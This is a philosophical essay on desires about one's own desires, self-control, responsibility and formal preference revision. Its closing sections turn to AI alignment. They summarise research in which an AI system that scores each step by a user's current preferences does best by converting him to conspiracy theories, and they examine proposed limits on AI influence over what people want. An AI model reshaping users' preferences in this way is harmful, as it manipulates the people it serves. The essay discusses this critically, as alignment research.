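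Watson can explain some versions of the case. He pointed out that upbringing can leave people with an aversion, to divorce for example, that persists after they stop seeing any justification for it. Such an aversion is not one of their values. So if Daniel no longer believes what his church taught him but still feels ashamed, Watson can say that the shame does not speak for him. But Watson's examples of people estranged from their own desires also include a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees nothing in their favour. If Daniel sincerely agrees with his church, Watson's theory seems to imply that the shame speaks for him, just as Frankfurt's does.

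### Wanting to want what looks good

Daniel's wish to be attracted to women would also have pleased his congregation. In *Wanting To Want*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that this kind of benefit usually explains conflicts between what people want and what they want to want. In his view, people want what is useful to them, but they want to want what makes them look good to others.

Hanson's example is how people choose partners and friends. Most people can easily tell whether someone is good-looking, but cleverness is harder to judge. A person who can judge it well is probably clever too, and would have good reason to give it a lot of weight. So people make a good impression if others believe they value cleverness highly. Hanson proposes that evolution may have led people to overestimate how much they care about cleverness, because they deceive others more easily if they have deceived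 themselves. They are then disturbed to notice how much they care about looks.

If Hanson is right, a higher desire may be more like a public image than a person's deepest commitment. Peeters raises a similar worry about Frankfurt's example of a man who wants to congratulate an acquaintance but also feels a spiteful wish to injure him. The man identifies with the wish to congratulate, but Peeters suggests that he may do so mainly because he wants other people, and himself, to think well of him.

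Hanson offers an evolutionary argument but no experiments, and it fits some cases better than others. Ruth would want to lose her craving even if nobody else knew about it, because she is afraid of lung disease. A desire can also begin as a way of impressing people and become sincere. A man who takes up charity work for his reputation may eventually be willing to do it anonymously. Still, Hanson's suggestion is a reason not to assume that a desire is better just because it is higher. He notes himself that valuing cleverness over looks is not obviously morally better.

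### Experiments on the true self

Experimental philosophers have asked ordinary people which of an agent's desires belong to the agent's true self, meaning who the agent is deep down. Knobe (2024) argues from this research in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* that people do not base their answers on which desire the agent rejects. He uses three cases about a woman called Sandra.

| What Sandra wants | What she wishes she wanted | Where people tend to place her true self |
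|---|---|---|
| To take heroin, to which she is addicted | To stop craving heroin and live differently | With the wish to stop |
| To avoid heroin, which repels her | To lose her aversion and fit in with friends who use it | With the aversion |
| To study subject A, which she reads about at night | To want only subject B, which she thinks she ought to study | With the desire for A |

In the first case, Sandra rejects a desire that most people also think is bad, so the effect of her rejection can't be separated from the effect of their judgment. The second case separates the two by having her reject a desire that most people think is good, and they tend to count that desire as part of her true self. In the third case, neither subject is better than the other, so any effect of Sandra's rejection should be easier to see. Knobe reports that people usually identify her true self with the desire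 she is trying to get rid of, which is the opposite of what Frankfurt's theory would suggest.

Knobe's explanation is that people tend to assume a person's true self draws them towards what is good. People seem to think about other things in the same way. For example, a reader who finds one valuable idea in a paper full of pointless material will tend to see that idea as the paper's real essence. Knobe speculates that philosophers came to link the true self with reflection because the urges people reject in everyday life are usually bad.

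This explanation also fits the difference between Daniel and the addict. Readers who think that heroin is bad and that relationships between men are not will side with the addict's higher desire and Daniel's lower one. The explanation also predicts that members of Daniel's church would think his shame reflects his true self.

Knobe reports the direction of the findings but no sample sizes or percentages. The third case may not be entirely neutral either. Someone who stays up late reading about a subject evidently enjoys it, and people may suspect that Sandra feels she ought to study the other one because of pressure from her parents. If so, they are not responding only to which of her desires is higher.

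The findings damage Frankfurt's examples more than his theory. If people react to the unwilling addict as they do because they think heroin is bad, their reaction is not evidence that second-order volitions have authority. But Frankfurt wanted to know when a person is active and when they are a bystander to their own desires, not how people use the phrase "true self". Most people could be wrong about the answer. The unwilling addict would still be struggling against his craving and losing even if people had no objection to heroin.

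The popular view is also doubtful as a replacement for Frankfurt's. Suppose two people disagree about whether Daniel's attraction is wrong, and each takes the side of him they approve of to be his true self. If the moral question has an objective answer, one of them may also be right about Daniel. Otherwise, their judgements reflect their own values more than his.

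## How many levels control can reach

A desire can represent Ruth even if she has no power to change it. That power raises the regress of control, because each want she uses to change another seems to need a further want to control it. Graham reaches this regress by correcting the saying that you can do what you want but can't want what you want, a version of the one credited to Schopenhauer. He thinks this is slightly wrong, since people do sometimes change what they want. He finds it closer to the truth to say that you can't want to want what you want, but he can imagine someone deciding to stop wanting to like classical music. Each extra "want to" makes the exceptions rarer, and he thinks three or four must be enough to eliminate them in practice. He concludes that some statement of the form "you can't (want to)\* want what you want" is true. The asterisk, from a notation programmers use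 to search text, means any number of repetitions.

Graham compares adding "want to"s to adding 9s to 0.999, which brings the number arbitrarily close to 1. The comparison doesn't quite fit his conclusion, because the number never reaches 1. By analogy, there should be a few exceptions at every level, but he concludes that at some level there are none. He could reply that nobody has infinitely many orders of desire. But if Ruth has no sixth-order desires, she fails to control them only in the trivial sense that she has none to control.

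### Three claims about where control ends

Graham ends by saying that "ultimately you get back to a want that you don't control". This could mean any of three things:

- A finite mind has a highest order of desire, with no desire above it.
- Every explanation of a change in someone's wants ends in a want that they did not choose.
- Some want lies beyond a person's influence for ever.

The first two claims are probably true, but neither implies the third, and only the third would set a permanent limit on control.

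Ruth's highest desire so far is of the fourth order. She thinks her resentment of her sister's nagging is a smoker's excuse, and she wants to be rid of the third-order desire it gave her. If brooding about her motives starts to distract her when she is with her children, she may then want to stop minding so much. That would be a fifth-order desire, and her love for her children would be enough to explain it. A finite mind can hold only so many desires at once, but that limit doesn't determine which desire it can form next. Similarly, a person with two hands can't pick up every cup on a table at once, but may be able to pick up any one of them.

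Explanations of why someone wants something eventually end. Ruth lost her craving because she cared about her health, and she cared about her health because she loved her children, which she never chose to do. But people may still be able to change a want they did not choose. Nobody chooses the accent they grow up with, but some people later get rid of it on purpose.

At every moment some want is doing the controlling, but it doesn't follow that control has a permanent limit, a want that can never be controlled. The two claims are easy to confuse because they sound alike. A ship at sea has somebody on watch at every hour of the night, but that doesn't mean some sailor never sleeps. In the same way, the want that does the controlling today may be the one that Ruth changes next year.

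A permanent limit would therefore have to come from something else. Biology might limit our control over thirst, which nobody seems able to give up for good. A limit could also arise in an agent with only one basic want, whose other wants were all means to satisfying it. That agent would have no reason to weaken its basic want, except in the unusual case where doing so was the best way to satisfy it. But people seem to want many things for their own sake, so one want can give them a reason to change another.

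### Control in a loop

Nadia, another invented character, moves to a new city and badly wants her new friends' approval. They admire people who love painting. Painting bores her, but she wishes it didn't, only because of them, so she takes a weekly class. In the second year she starts to paint on days when nobody will ask her about it. By the fourth year she wants to paint well, but she notices that she abandons any picture her friends dislike, so she wants to care less about what they think. She stops showing them unfinished work, and after some months their approval matters much less to her.

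Nadia's wish for approval first made her want to enjoy painting, so she cultivated a taste for it. Later, her love of painting led her to weaken her wish for approval, which had helped cause its own decline. Each want controlled the other at a different time, so neither had permanent control.

Both changes were cases of second-order control, because Nadia wanted each of them and acted to produce it. If painting had instead left her no time to see her friends, she might have stopped caring about their approval without ever wanting to. The causes would still have formed a loop, but she would not have controlled the second change, just as a smoker who loses the taste for tobacco because of flu does not control that loss.

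The loop also depended on Nadia coming to value painting for its own sake. If she had gone on painting only to please her friends, painting could hardly have given her a reason to care less about pleasing them. Her case is a counterexample to the idea that control must come from a want that nothing else controls, but it does not show that every want can take part in such a loop. A critic can still point out that Nadia did not choose her original wish for approval or the temperament that made her respond to painting.

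### Strawson on ultimate responsibility

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, turns this point into an argument that nobody is ever truly responsible for what they do. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. When people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are mentally.
2. So to be truly responsible for an action, they must be truly responsible for how they are mentally, at least in certain respects.
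3. To be responsible for that, they must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in becoming so.
4. They could make such a choice only by using preferences, values or ideals that they already had.
5. They must then be responsible for those too, and so must have chosen them by using earlier ones, and so on.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

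If someone has what Strawson calls true responsibility, it at least makes sense to say that they could justly be punished with eternal torment in hell or rewarded with eternal bliss in heaven for what they did. He thinks many people believe they have this kind of responsibility, including people who don't believe in hell. Chance would not make anyone truly responsible, since nobody is responsible for a random event.

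Hartman points out in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that even a being with an infinite past could not meet Strawson's condition. Some act would have to make the being responsible for the first time, but the being could perform that act responsibly only if it was already responsible. The condition is therefore logically impossible to meet, so the argument does not depend on the series being too long for a human life.

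Strawson considers three replies. Compatibilists reject the second step because they think a person is responsible if they act without certain constraints, such as threats, obsessions or hypnotic commands. Strawson grants that people can be responsible in this sense but denies that this could make a punishment ultimately fair. Robert Kane holds that people partly make themselves through efforts of will in difficult choices, when earlier causes have not settled the outcome. Strawson asks why someone whose effort turns out well is not merely lucky. The third reply is that a self separate from a person's character makes the decision. Strawson answers that this self must also decide as it does because of the way it is, or by chance, so the same problem applies to it.

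Another way to escape the regress is through circular explanation. *Freedom and Forfeiture* argues that two choices made at the same time can at least partly explain each other. But one could still ask why the person made that pair of choices rather than another.

Hartman himself replies that Strawson asks for more than ordinary morality does. If two judges would both take a bribe but only one is offered it, people blame the one who takes it more, although only luck separates the two. People also feel that luck shouldn't affect what anyone deserves, so common sense doesn't clearly support either side. Hartman suspects that Strawson's condition attracts people because they generalise from extreme cases, such as Susan Wolf's example of JoJo, a dictator's son whose upbringing taught him to share his father's cruel values. Most people's upbringing leaves them better able to recognise moral reasons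 than JoJo's did.

Hartman replaces Strawson's regress with an account in which responsibility emerges by degrees. When a child first becomes able to respond to reasons, she is slightly responsible for some of her actions. Those actions help to shape her character, for which she also becomes slightly responsible, and she is then more responsible for what she does next. This is a fair description of how parents treat children as they grow up. Strawson would presumably answer that if the process starts from luck, every later stage is also a matter of luck, however gradual it is.

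Whoever is right about responsibility, the argument does not show that people lack control over their desires. Strawson says that people can change themselves in some respects, though he thinks North Americans tend to exaggerate this and Europeans perhaps underestimate it. When he asks why people take deliberate steps to reshape their characters, his answer always leads back to heredity, early experience or chance.

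An argument against control would need a different second step, that a person controls an action only if they control everything in their mind that explains it. This is plainly too strong, because a driver controls her car even though she steers well partly because of reflexes she was born with. Ruth may have inherited the stubbornness that kept her out of the café for months, but she still used it to get rid of her craving. Strawson's argument supports the claim that explanations end in something a person did not choose, but it gives no reason to think that any particular want is permanently beyond a person's control.

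### How many levels people can follow

Graham finds it hard even to imagine what it would mean to change a want several levels up. Psychologists have studied how well people can follow thoughts about other people's thoughts, which poses a similar difficulty.

O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015), in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, reported that people can follow at least seven levels of mindreading. They showed 66 students filmed stories, some performed by actors and others told by a narrator. The students then chose which of two clips fitted each story. At the fourth level, for instance, they had to tell whether Stephen knows that Elaine knows that Bernard thinks she doesn't know him well enough to go out with him.

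Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, argued that people could often get such questions right without following the whole chain. They shortened a true-or-false question from another study in 16 ways. The question was supposed to require nine levels, but the answer stayed the same in 14 of the shortened versions. They found this or similar problems in more than half the questions from that study and the one by O'Grady and colleagues.

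They therefore wrote new stories in which someone who followed only part of the chain would usually get a different answer. In one, a child's drawing keeps getting moved while various relatives are out of sight. Participants had to work out where Peter thinks that Mary thinks that Mum thinks that Dad thinks that Gran thinks the drawing is. They chose from seven options, so guessing would succeed about 14% of the time.

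| Five-level questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Older stories | 80% |
| New stories | 17% |
| New stories, second sample | 15% |
| New stories, with help and a £10 bonus for getting everything right | 45% |

The help included a practice story, encouragement to take time and use pen and paper, and easier questions that built up to the fifth level. Even so, most participants answered correctly on both stories only at the first two levels. Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, also found that 110 adolescents and young adults understood the third to fifth levels less well than the first two. One of their tests was of the older type that O'Grady and colleagues had criticised. Ian Apperly (2025), in *What makes social abilities sophisticated?*, calls the evidence for very high levels weak, though he co-authored the study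 by Wilson and colleagues and so is not an independent judge of it.

This is difficult partly because the possibilities multiply. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, two people play hide-and-seek with two hiding places. A spectator has four possible thoughts to consider at the first level and 64 at the fifth. Desires about one's own desires multiply too. Ruth can want to smoke or want not to, and at each further order she can want to have or to lack any of the desires at the order below. She therefore has two possible desires at the first order, four at the second, eight at the third and 32 at the fifth.

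The limit may apply to the depth of a thought more than to its overall complexity. *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* gives an example in which you expect to regret correcting a friend's small mistake, because you fear she will think you think she knows little. This thought combines two chains of three levels, yet it is easy to follow. The example suggests that depth matters more, but doesn't test it. If the limit is mainly on depth, Ruth could keep track of a dozen second-order desires more easily than one sixth-order desire.

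Participants in these studies answered questions about other people's minds, mostly about beliefs, so the results are only indirect evidence about people's desires about their own desires. They do suggest another explanation for the rarity that Graham noticed. People may seldom change their fourth-order desires because they seldom think clearly about them, even if they could change them. Everyday language can make a high-order desire easier to think about. For example, "I want to stop beating myself up about wanting to smoke" is close to a third-order desire, but it is easy to understand.

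### What a third order adds

A third-order desire may be unnecessary even when second-order desires conflict, which is when it seems most useful. Levine, in *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?*, imagines someone who wishes he were more conservative and also wishes he were more radical. A third-order desire to be rid of one of these wishes could settle the conflict. But he would need some reason to form it, and the obvious way to find one is to think about politics. Once he had decided which policies were right, one of his wishes would probably fade without a third-order desire.

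A third-order desire matters more when a second-order desire does harm. Suppose Ruth's wish to be free of her craving makes her so anxious that she smokes to calm down. She would do well to want that wish to be less intense, and this would change what she does. For example, she might stop reading leaflets about lung disease.

A third-order desire cannot guarantee that the desires below it are Ruth's own. Holton observes in *Frankfurt II* that a hypnotist who could implant a second-order desire could also implant a third-order one, and that at every level one can ask whether the person holds the desire freely.

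*Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) also raises a puzzle about how higher-order desires could add anything, using the example of the unwilling addict. Suppose his desire for heroin has a strength of 10 and his desire for health a strength of 6. If his second-order desires are only means to these ends, he should want, with a strength of 6, to lose his desire for heroin because it damages his health. But he should also want, with a strength of 10, to lose his desire for health because it gets in the way of taking heroin. The stronger desire would win at the second order and at every order above, yet the unwilling addict wants to lose his desire for heroin.

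The essay suggests that the heroin addict's second-order desire is conditional. It would lapse if he stopped caring about his health, but while he cares, it has a strength of its own. The essay's preferred solution, however, is that he judges health to be better than heroin, and this judgement gives him a desire to be rid of the addiction.

The strengths of the two desires may also change during the day. If the addict's craving has a strength of 3 at breakfast and 10 by the afternoon, his concern for his health is stronger at breakfast, and he can use the morning to arrange treatment. This would not explain the case of an addict whose craving never weakened, but for many people it would explain how an ordinary desire can change one that is stronger at other times, without any added strength from a higher-level desire.

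### One body of desires

This suggests replacing the ladder with a single set of desires that can be about anything, including other desires. Ruth wants her children to be happy, wants a cigarette, wants to be rid of her craving, and wants to worry less about it. Any of these desires can give her a reason to change any other. Nadia's loop is easier to describe this way, because her love of painting and her wish for approval each change the other in turn. A program that can edit its own editing rules has a similar structure.

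A person can also have desires that don't fit into the hierarchy of orders. Suppose Ruth wants none of her desires, including this one, to make her unkind. Because this desire is partly about itself, it would have to be one order higher than itself. It therefore has no order, although it is easy to understand.

Some desires that include themselves lead to a contradiction. If Ruth wished that none of her wishes would come true, and none of her other wishes did, this wish would come true if and only if it did not. The ladder avoids the problem because no desire on it can be about itself. But most desires that include themselves are harmless, and orders remain a convenient way to describe what a desire is about.

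Some philosophers have tried to end the regress with desires that apply to themselves. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* discusses a highest-order desire for wholeness and sufficiency. Every desire, including this one, is an instance of it, so no higher desire is possible. Keith Lehrer proposes a "power preference", which *Ultimate Freedom Beyond Free Will* describes as looping back on to itself. According to *Ultimate Preference and Explanation*, the power preference can explain a choice without appeal to whatever explains the preference, because when one thing explains a second and the second explains a third, the first doesn't always explain the third.

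Lehrer may be right that an explanation can properly stop there, just as "she wanted to see her daughter" can explain a journey without an account of why parents love their children. But the fact that a preference includes wanting to have that preference doesn't put it under anyone's control. A fanatic may be devoted to his cause and to staying devoted. He could still come to want his devotion weakened if he also loved his brother and saw that his devotion was driving his brother away.

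## How a ranking of preferences can revise preferences

When someone changes one preference, they may have to change others. If Ruth decides to rank going without a cigarette above having one, she has to work out where nicotine gum belongs in the ranking. Logicians use rankings to study this kind of change because anyone can check whether a ranking contradicts itself. A meta-preference can settle which preferences Ruth gives up when she cannot keep them all.

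### Preferences as things to rank

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey treated preferences as things that people can rank. In his theory of decision, a preference compares two propositions, each describing a way things might be. "Ruth smokes" is a proposition, but so is "Ruth prefers smoking to not smoking", so she can have preferences about whether that is true as well. Jeffrey set this out in *Preference among Preferences* (1974), which he revised for the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). If S stands for smoking and "pref" for "is preferred to", Ruth's position is:

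- S pref not-S. She prefers smoking to not smoking.
- (not-S pref S) pref (S pref not-S). She would rather prefer not smoking than prefer smoking.

An agent can have a preference and also prefer not to have it, just as she can have conflicting desires of different orders. That she has this second preference is also a proposition, so she can rank it against other propositions.

It is less clear what it means to prefer a preference. *Preference over preferences*, an early version of a paper by the economist Jun Hyun Ji, defines it as preferring to behave as if one had that preference. The later version, Ji (2026), *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, opens with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. Her husband asks why she didn't tell him to do them, and she answers that he should want to. In Ji's model, she values his choice partly for its outcome and partly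 for what it reveals about his preferences. Similarly, Ruth reveals more about her preferences by refusing an open packet than by not smoking on an aeroplane, where smoking is banned. The early version's definition is more useful to an observer than to Ruth, who could behave for years as if she preferred not to smoke and still have the craving she wants to lose.

Amartya Sen made a related proposal in *Rational Fools* (1977). Economists often used one ranking to represent what a person chooses, what serves their interests and what they think they should do. Sen objected that these can differ, and that someone with a single ranking for every purpose would be something of a fool. He suggested that people can also rank the rankings themselves, for example by how moral they are. Such a ranking can express a wish to enjoy smoking less.

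The number of possible rankings soon becomes unmanageable. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and those six rankings can themselves be ranked in 720 ways. It is simpler to rank the separate comparisons that make up a single ranking, and *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) develops Sen's suggestion this way.

### Accepting a demand without contradiction

"AGM" refers to Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published a theory of belief change in 1985. Someone who accepts a new belief may have to give up old ones that conflict with it, and the theory describes how to do this without losing more than necessary. Haret and Wallner apply the same idea to preferences. Their method needs two inputs:

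- an existing ranking, which places the options in a line from best to worst with no ties
- a demand, which consists of one or more new comparisons that the person must accept, and which may leave some options unranked

The method is the same whether the demand comes from a moral commitment, a second-order preference or a website user who wants search results in a different order.

Ruth ranks a cigarette above gum and gum above having nothing. These are direct comparisons, meaning comparisons between neighbours in her ranking. She now accepts the demand to rank having nothing above a cigarette. Keeping both old comparisons would create a cycle, so she has to drop at least one of them.

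| What Ruth keeps | What she drops | Her new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette above gum | Gum above nothing | Nothing, cigarette, gum |
| Gum above nothing | Cigarette above gum | Gum, nothing, cigarette |
| Neither | Both | Nothing above cigarette, with gum unranked |

Which of these results follows depends on Ruth's meta-preference between the two comparisons. If she cares more about "gum above nothing", because gum helps her through withdrawal, gum ends up at the top. If she cares more about "cigarette above gum", because she finds gum disgusting, gum ends up at the bottom. If she cares about them equally, she drops both comparisons.

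None of these results is the complete reversal that Ruth would like, which ranks having nothing first, gum second and the cigarette last. That ranking contains "nothing above gum" and "gum above cigarette", which are in neither her old ranking nor the demand. To get it, she would have to demand those comparisons too.

For longer rankings, the procedure has three steps:

1. Ruth starts with the demand and adds every comparison from her old ranking that is not part of a cycle.
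2. From the direct comparisons that remain, she takes those she values most. She adds them if this creates no cycle, and otherwise skips them.
3. She repeats this with the comparisons she values next most, until she has considered them all.

She adds or skips equally valued comparisons together, which is why she loses both when they tie. A tie may also leave gum without a place in her ranking, and then she can't use the method again, because it must start from a complete ranking. If her meta-preference has no ties, she always ends with a complete ranking.

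### Four rules for a reasonable revision

Haret and Wallner also state four rules, or postulates, that a method of revision should obey whatever steps it uses. In words, they are:

1. The result consists of the demand, some or none of the old direct comparisons, and whatever follows from these. It contains no cycle.
2. The result keeps every comparison that was not part of a cycle.
3. Accepting two demands at once gives no comparison that the person would not get by accepting one and then simply adding the other.
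4. If adding the other demand in this way creates no cycle, accepting both at once gives every comparison in that result.

The opening rule prevents Ruth from acquiring preferences without any basis. For example, she can't rank "nothing" above both the cigarette and gum while having no view about which of those two is better. Ranking "nothing" above gum would follow from the demand only if she still ranked the cigarette above gum, and she has dropped that comparison.

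Rules 3 and 4 are meant to keep her choices stable. If she values one comparison more than another, she should not reverse that ranking just because a further demand arrives. However, these rules hold only when the demands are "coordinated", which means roughly that the further demand does not stop her from keeping a set of old comparisons she could have kept before, unless it settles one of them directly.

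Suppose Ruth ranks a cigarette first, then gum, then a walk, then nothing. She values "cigarette above gum" most, "gum above walk" next and "walk above nothing" least. If she accepts "nothing above cigarette", she drops only "walk above nothing". But if she also accepts "walk above cigarette", she cannot keep both "cigarette above gum" and "gum above walk", because together they put the cigarette above the walk. She drops "gum above walk", which she values less. She can then keep "walk above nothing", even though she values it least, because it no longer conflicts with her other preferences. Her ranking becomes walk, nothing, cigarette, gum.

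This violates rule 3, even though Ruth has followed her meta-preference at every step. Haret and Wallner prove that methods like theirs are guaranteed to satisfy rules 3 and 4 only for coordinated demands. They conclude that these two rules should apply only to such demands.

### Inferring a meta-preference from what someone gives up

With that restriction, Haret and Wallner prove that anyone who revises their preferences by ranking comparisons obeys all four rules, and that anyone who obeys the rules revises as if they had such a ranking. An observer can work out what that ranking is.

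The observer finds out which comparisons Ruth values more by forcing her to choose between them. If she accepts "nothing above cigarette", she cannot keep both "cigarette above gum" and "gum above nothing". If she keeps only "gum above nothing", she must value that comparison more. With four options, the observer could test "cigarette above gum" against "walk above nothing" by asking her to accept both "gum above walk" and "nothing above cigarette". She would then have to give up at least one of the two comparisons being tested.

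The words "as if" matter because Ruth might keep "gum above nothing" on a nurse's instructions, without an opinion about her own preferences. She could also follow all four rules in response to a demand that a hypnotist had planted. The theorem is about whether her revisions are consistent, and consistent revisions don't always involve second-order control.

### Adding a third level

Ruth's meta-preferences may also conflict. At breakfast she thinks about withdrawal and cares more about "gum above nothing". After lunch she thinks about the taste of gum and cares more about "cigarette above gum". A third-level preference can decide between these two meta-preferences. If she would rather be guided by the one she has at breakfast, when she is calmer, she keeps "gum above nothing" and her final ranking is gum, then nothing, then cigarette.

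One could apply the method again at this level, treating the comparisons as the options. Each ranking has one fewer direct comparison than it has options, so the levels soon run out. Four options in a line have three direct comparisons, a ranking of those three has two, and a ranking of those two has one. Ruth started with three options, so her levels run out one step earlier, and at the third level she can only keep her meta-preference or reverse it.

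Ruth can use this method to fit a demand into a ranking, but at every level she still needs some reason to accept that demand, so the regress of control remains.

### Whether the higher level should always win

In Haret and Wallner's method, the demand overrides Ruth's conflicting preference, however strongly she held it. If the demand expresses a second-order preference, that preference therefore always prevails.

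In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong proposes a way for an AI system to learn what people want. The system starts with the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals and corrects them for bias. Something counts as a bias only if the person agrees, at some level, that it is one. Higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones, so a third-order preference for imagination can overrule part of a second-order preference for avoiding procrastination.

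Armstrong gives a good example of why a third level of preferences can be useful. Many people want their choice between two desserts not to depend on whether the restaurant also has a third. But a guest who doesn't want to seem greedy may take the second-largest slice of cake, and which slice that is depends on the other slices. With a third-order preference, the guest can approve of this exception to the second-order one.

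The rule is flawed because its result depends on where a person stops reflecting. Ruth's second-order desire counts against her craving. When she began to resent her sister's nagging, her third-order desire would have overruled the second-order one, and her fourth-order desire would then have overruled the third. A passing irritation could overrule a lifelong concern just because it is one level higher.

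Armstrong considered weighing the levels against each other but did not see how the weighting would work. He later co-wrote *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which states that a weak meta-preference "should not automatically override" a strong first-order preference.

The alternative is to put all of Ruth's preferences into one ordering. She then ranks whole situations, including facts about what she wants. She might value them as follows:

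| Situation | Value to Ruth |
|---|---|
| No craving, no cigarette | 10 |
| Craving, cigarette | 6 |
| Craving, no cigarette | 4 |
| No craving, cigarette | 1 |

Suppose a smoker who has a craving rates smoking at 6 and not smoking at 4, but rates having neither the craving nor the cigarette at 10. A treatment that removes the craving would gain her 4 points. If its expense and discomfort lower her score by 3 points whether or not it works, and failure leaves her craving unchanged, the treatment is worth trying when its chance of success is greater than three in four. Her wish to lose the craving gives her a reason to seek treatment, but no additional reason to refuse the cigarette in front of her unless refusing it would help weaken the craving.

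This is a more sensible way for Ruth to decide what to do because it accounts for how much she cares about each thing, but it is harder to apply. She needs a common scale for her craving and her wish to lose it, and Baker's examples suggest that there is often no fact about which of two desires is stronger. She must also avoid counting the same thing twice. If she wants to lose the craving only for her health, and the 10 already includes better health, she should not add points for the wish.

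Weighing a person's desires against each other does not settle which of them represents the person, which is the question Frankfurt's critics raised. If Daniel's shame were strong enough, the total weight could favour a treatment to remove his attraction to men.

### Whether repeated revision settles

A person who revises their preferences once may want to do it again. Steiner, in *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, points out that changing one's preferences will probably change one's meta-preferences, and so affect later changes. The person's preferences could eventually stabilize, cycle, or move steadily further from the original ones.

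If Ruth accepts the same demand twice in a row, her ranking doesn't change the second time, because it already satisfies the demand. But her ranking can cycle even when her demands are consistent with one another. Suppose she wants to rank gum above the cigarette and having nothing above gum, but accepts these demands one at a time. If she keeps "cigarette above nothing" whenever she has to choose between old comparisons, accepting each demand undoes the other.

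| Demand Ruth accepts | Her ranking afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | Cigarette, gum, nothing |
| Gum above cigarette | Gum, cigarette, nothing |
| Nothing above gum | Cigarette, nothing, gum |
| Gum above cigarette, again | Gum, cigarette, nothing |

Meeting either demand undoes what she did to meet the other, so she could go on forever. If she had accepted both at once, she would immediately have reached the ranking nothing, gum, cigarette. Her mistake is to deal with one demand at a time while keeping the comparison that conflicts with the two together.

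With three options, there are only six complete rankings. If Ruth's current ranking always determined which demand she accepted next and how she resolved any conflict, she would eventually settle on one ranking or cycle through the same few. To keep changing in new ways, she would need new options or outside influences.

Steiner compares such changes in preferences to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which represents a person who is still recognisably themselves but a little more consistent. Or it may run to the ocean, which represents a state that many different agents reach, each losing most of what made them distinctive. Steiner admits that real changes can be sudden jumps, which makes it harder to say what counts as nearby.

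Distance is a poor test of whether a change is good, though the fear behind the comparison is reasonable. Most smokers might converge on not wanting to smoke and be no worse for having that in common. A small change can also be terrible, such as ceasing to love one's children while keeping every other preference.

### Judging by the earlier self or the later one

We need a standard to call a change in someone's preferences an improvement, and the change may alter that person's standard. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem for AI systems that can influence their users in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function scores what happens, much as a utility function does. In their model, a person's reward function can change from one step to the next, and the AI system's actions affect how it changes.

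In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so showing him one scores -100 points. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further theory at 100 points. If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the system does best by converting him, as long as it interacts with him for more than two steps. If only his initial preferences count, it does best by leaving him alone. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies at the start, scoring by his initial preferences means showing him theories indefinitely, even if he later changes his mind.

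Following the earlier self's standard can also lead to misery. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if being one would not make him happy, but he dislikes the life once he becomes one. An assistant that followed his initial preferences would keep pushing him to write poetry long after he wanted to stop.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find serious problems with all of them. The following five differ most clearly in whose judgement counts.

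| Standard | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The self before the change | It can lock in early preferences |
| Real-time reward | Each self, about its own moment | It can reward making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The self at the end | It ignores earlier objections to the influence |
| Natural shifts | The selves the person would have had without the system | It ignores improvements the system could make possible |
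| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | It may permit only doing nothing |

ParetoUD lets the system act only if every possible self considers the result at least as good as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that cannot be made better for any self without becoming worse for another. This protects Bob, because his initial self objects to being converted. It is also very cautious, since any one self can veto a change.

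Whether Ruth's treatment would pass depends on what her present reward function covers. If it covers only cigarettes, the treatment looks like a loss to her, and she vetoes it. If it also covers her wish to be free of the craving, she may approve both as a smoker and as a former smoker. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly. They suggest letting reward functions assign value to the change from one reward function to another, as Ruth's meta-preference does.

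### A change that produces its own approval

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how AI systems may influence what people want. One of them, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied afterwards with what happened. Formally, D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε, where D is the person's dissatisfaction with the whole course of events τ, judged by their preferences at the end, θ_T, and ε is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

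Only the later self judges the change here, so a change that makes that self approve of it would pass. Suppose the tobacco company's secret implant has left Ruth satisfied with her craving at every level. When someone asks her about it afterwards, she is delighted. Her dissatisfaction is zero, so the change passes whatever the limit is.

Kanwal and Tran rely on other limits besides endorsement, three of which also have formal definitions. The table applies all four to the company's implant and to a treatment Ruth chooses in order to lose her craving.

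| Limit | The company's implant | The treatment Ruth chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence: her wants must not conflict too much | Passes | Passes |
| Reflective endorsement: she must not regret it too much | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence: her preferences must not move too far from a baseline | Fails if the change is large | Fails if the change is equally large |
| Epistemic integrity: her factual errors must not grow | Passes if it adds no false beliefs | Passes |

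Bounded influence is the only one of the four that stops the implant, but it can also stop the treatment. It compares Ruth's preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, and it limits both the gap at each moment and the sum of the gaps over time. Even a small, welcome change therefore adds more to that sum the longer it lasts.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran let the baseline vary by setting, such as a human tutor when the system is teaching. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for addiction. If the baseline for Ruth were good medical care, her treatment would pass and the implant would still fail. But whoever chose that baseline would already have decided that medical care is an acceptable influence and the company's implant is not.

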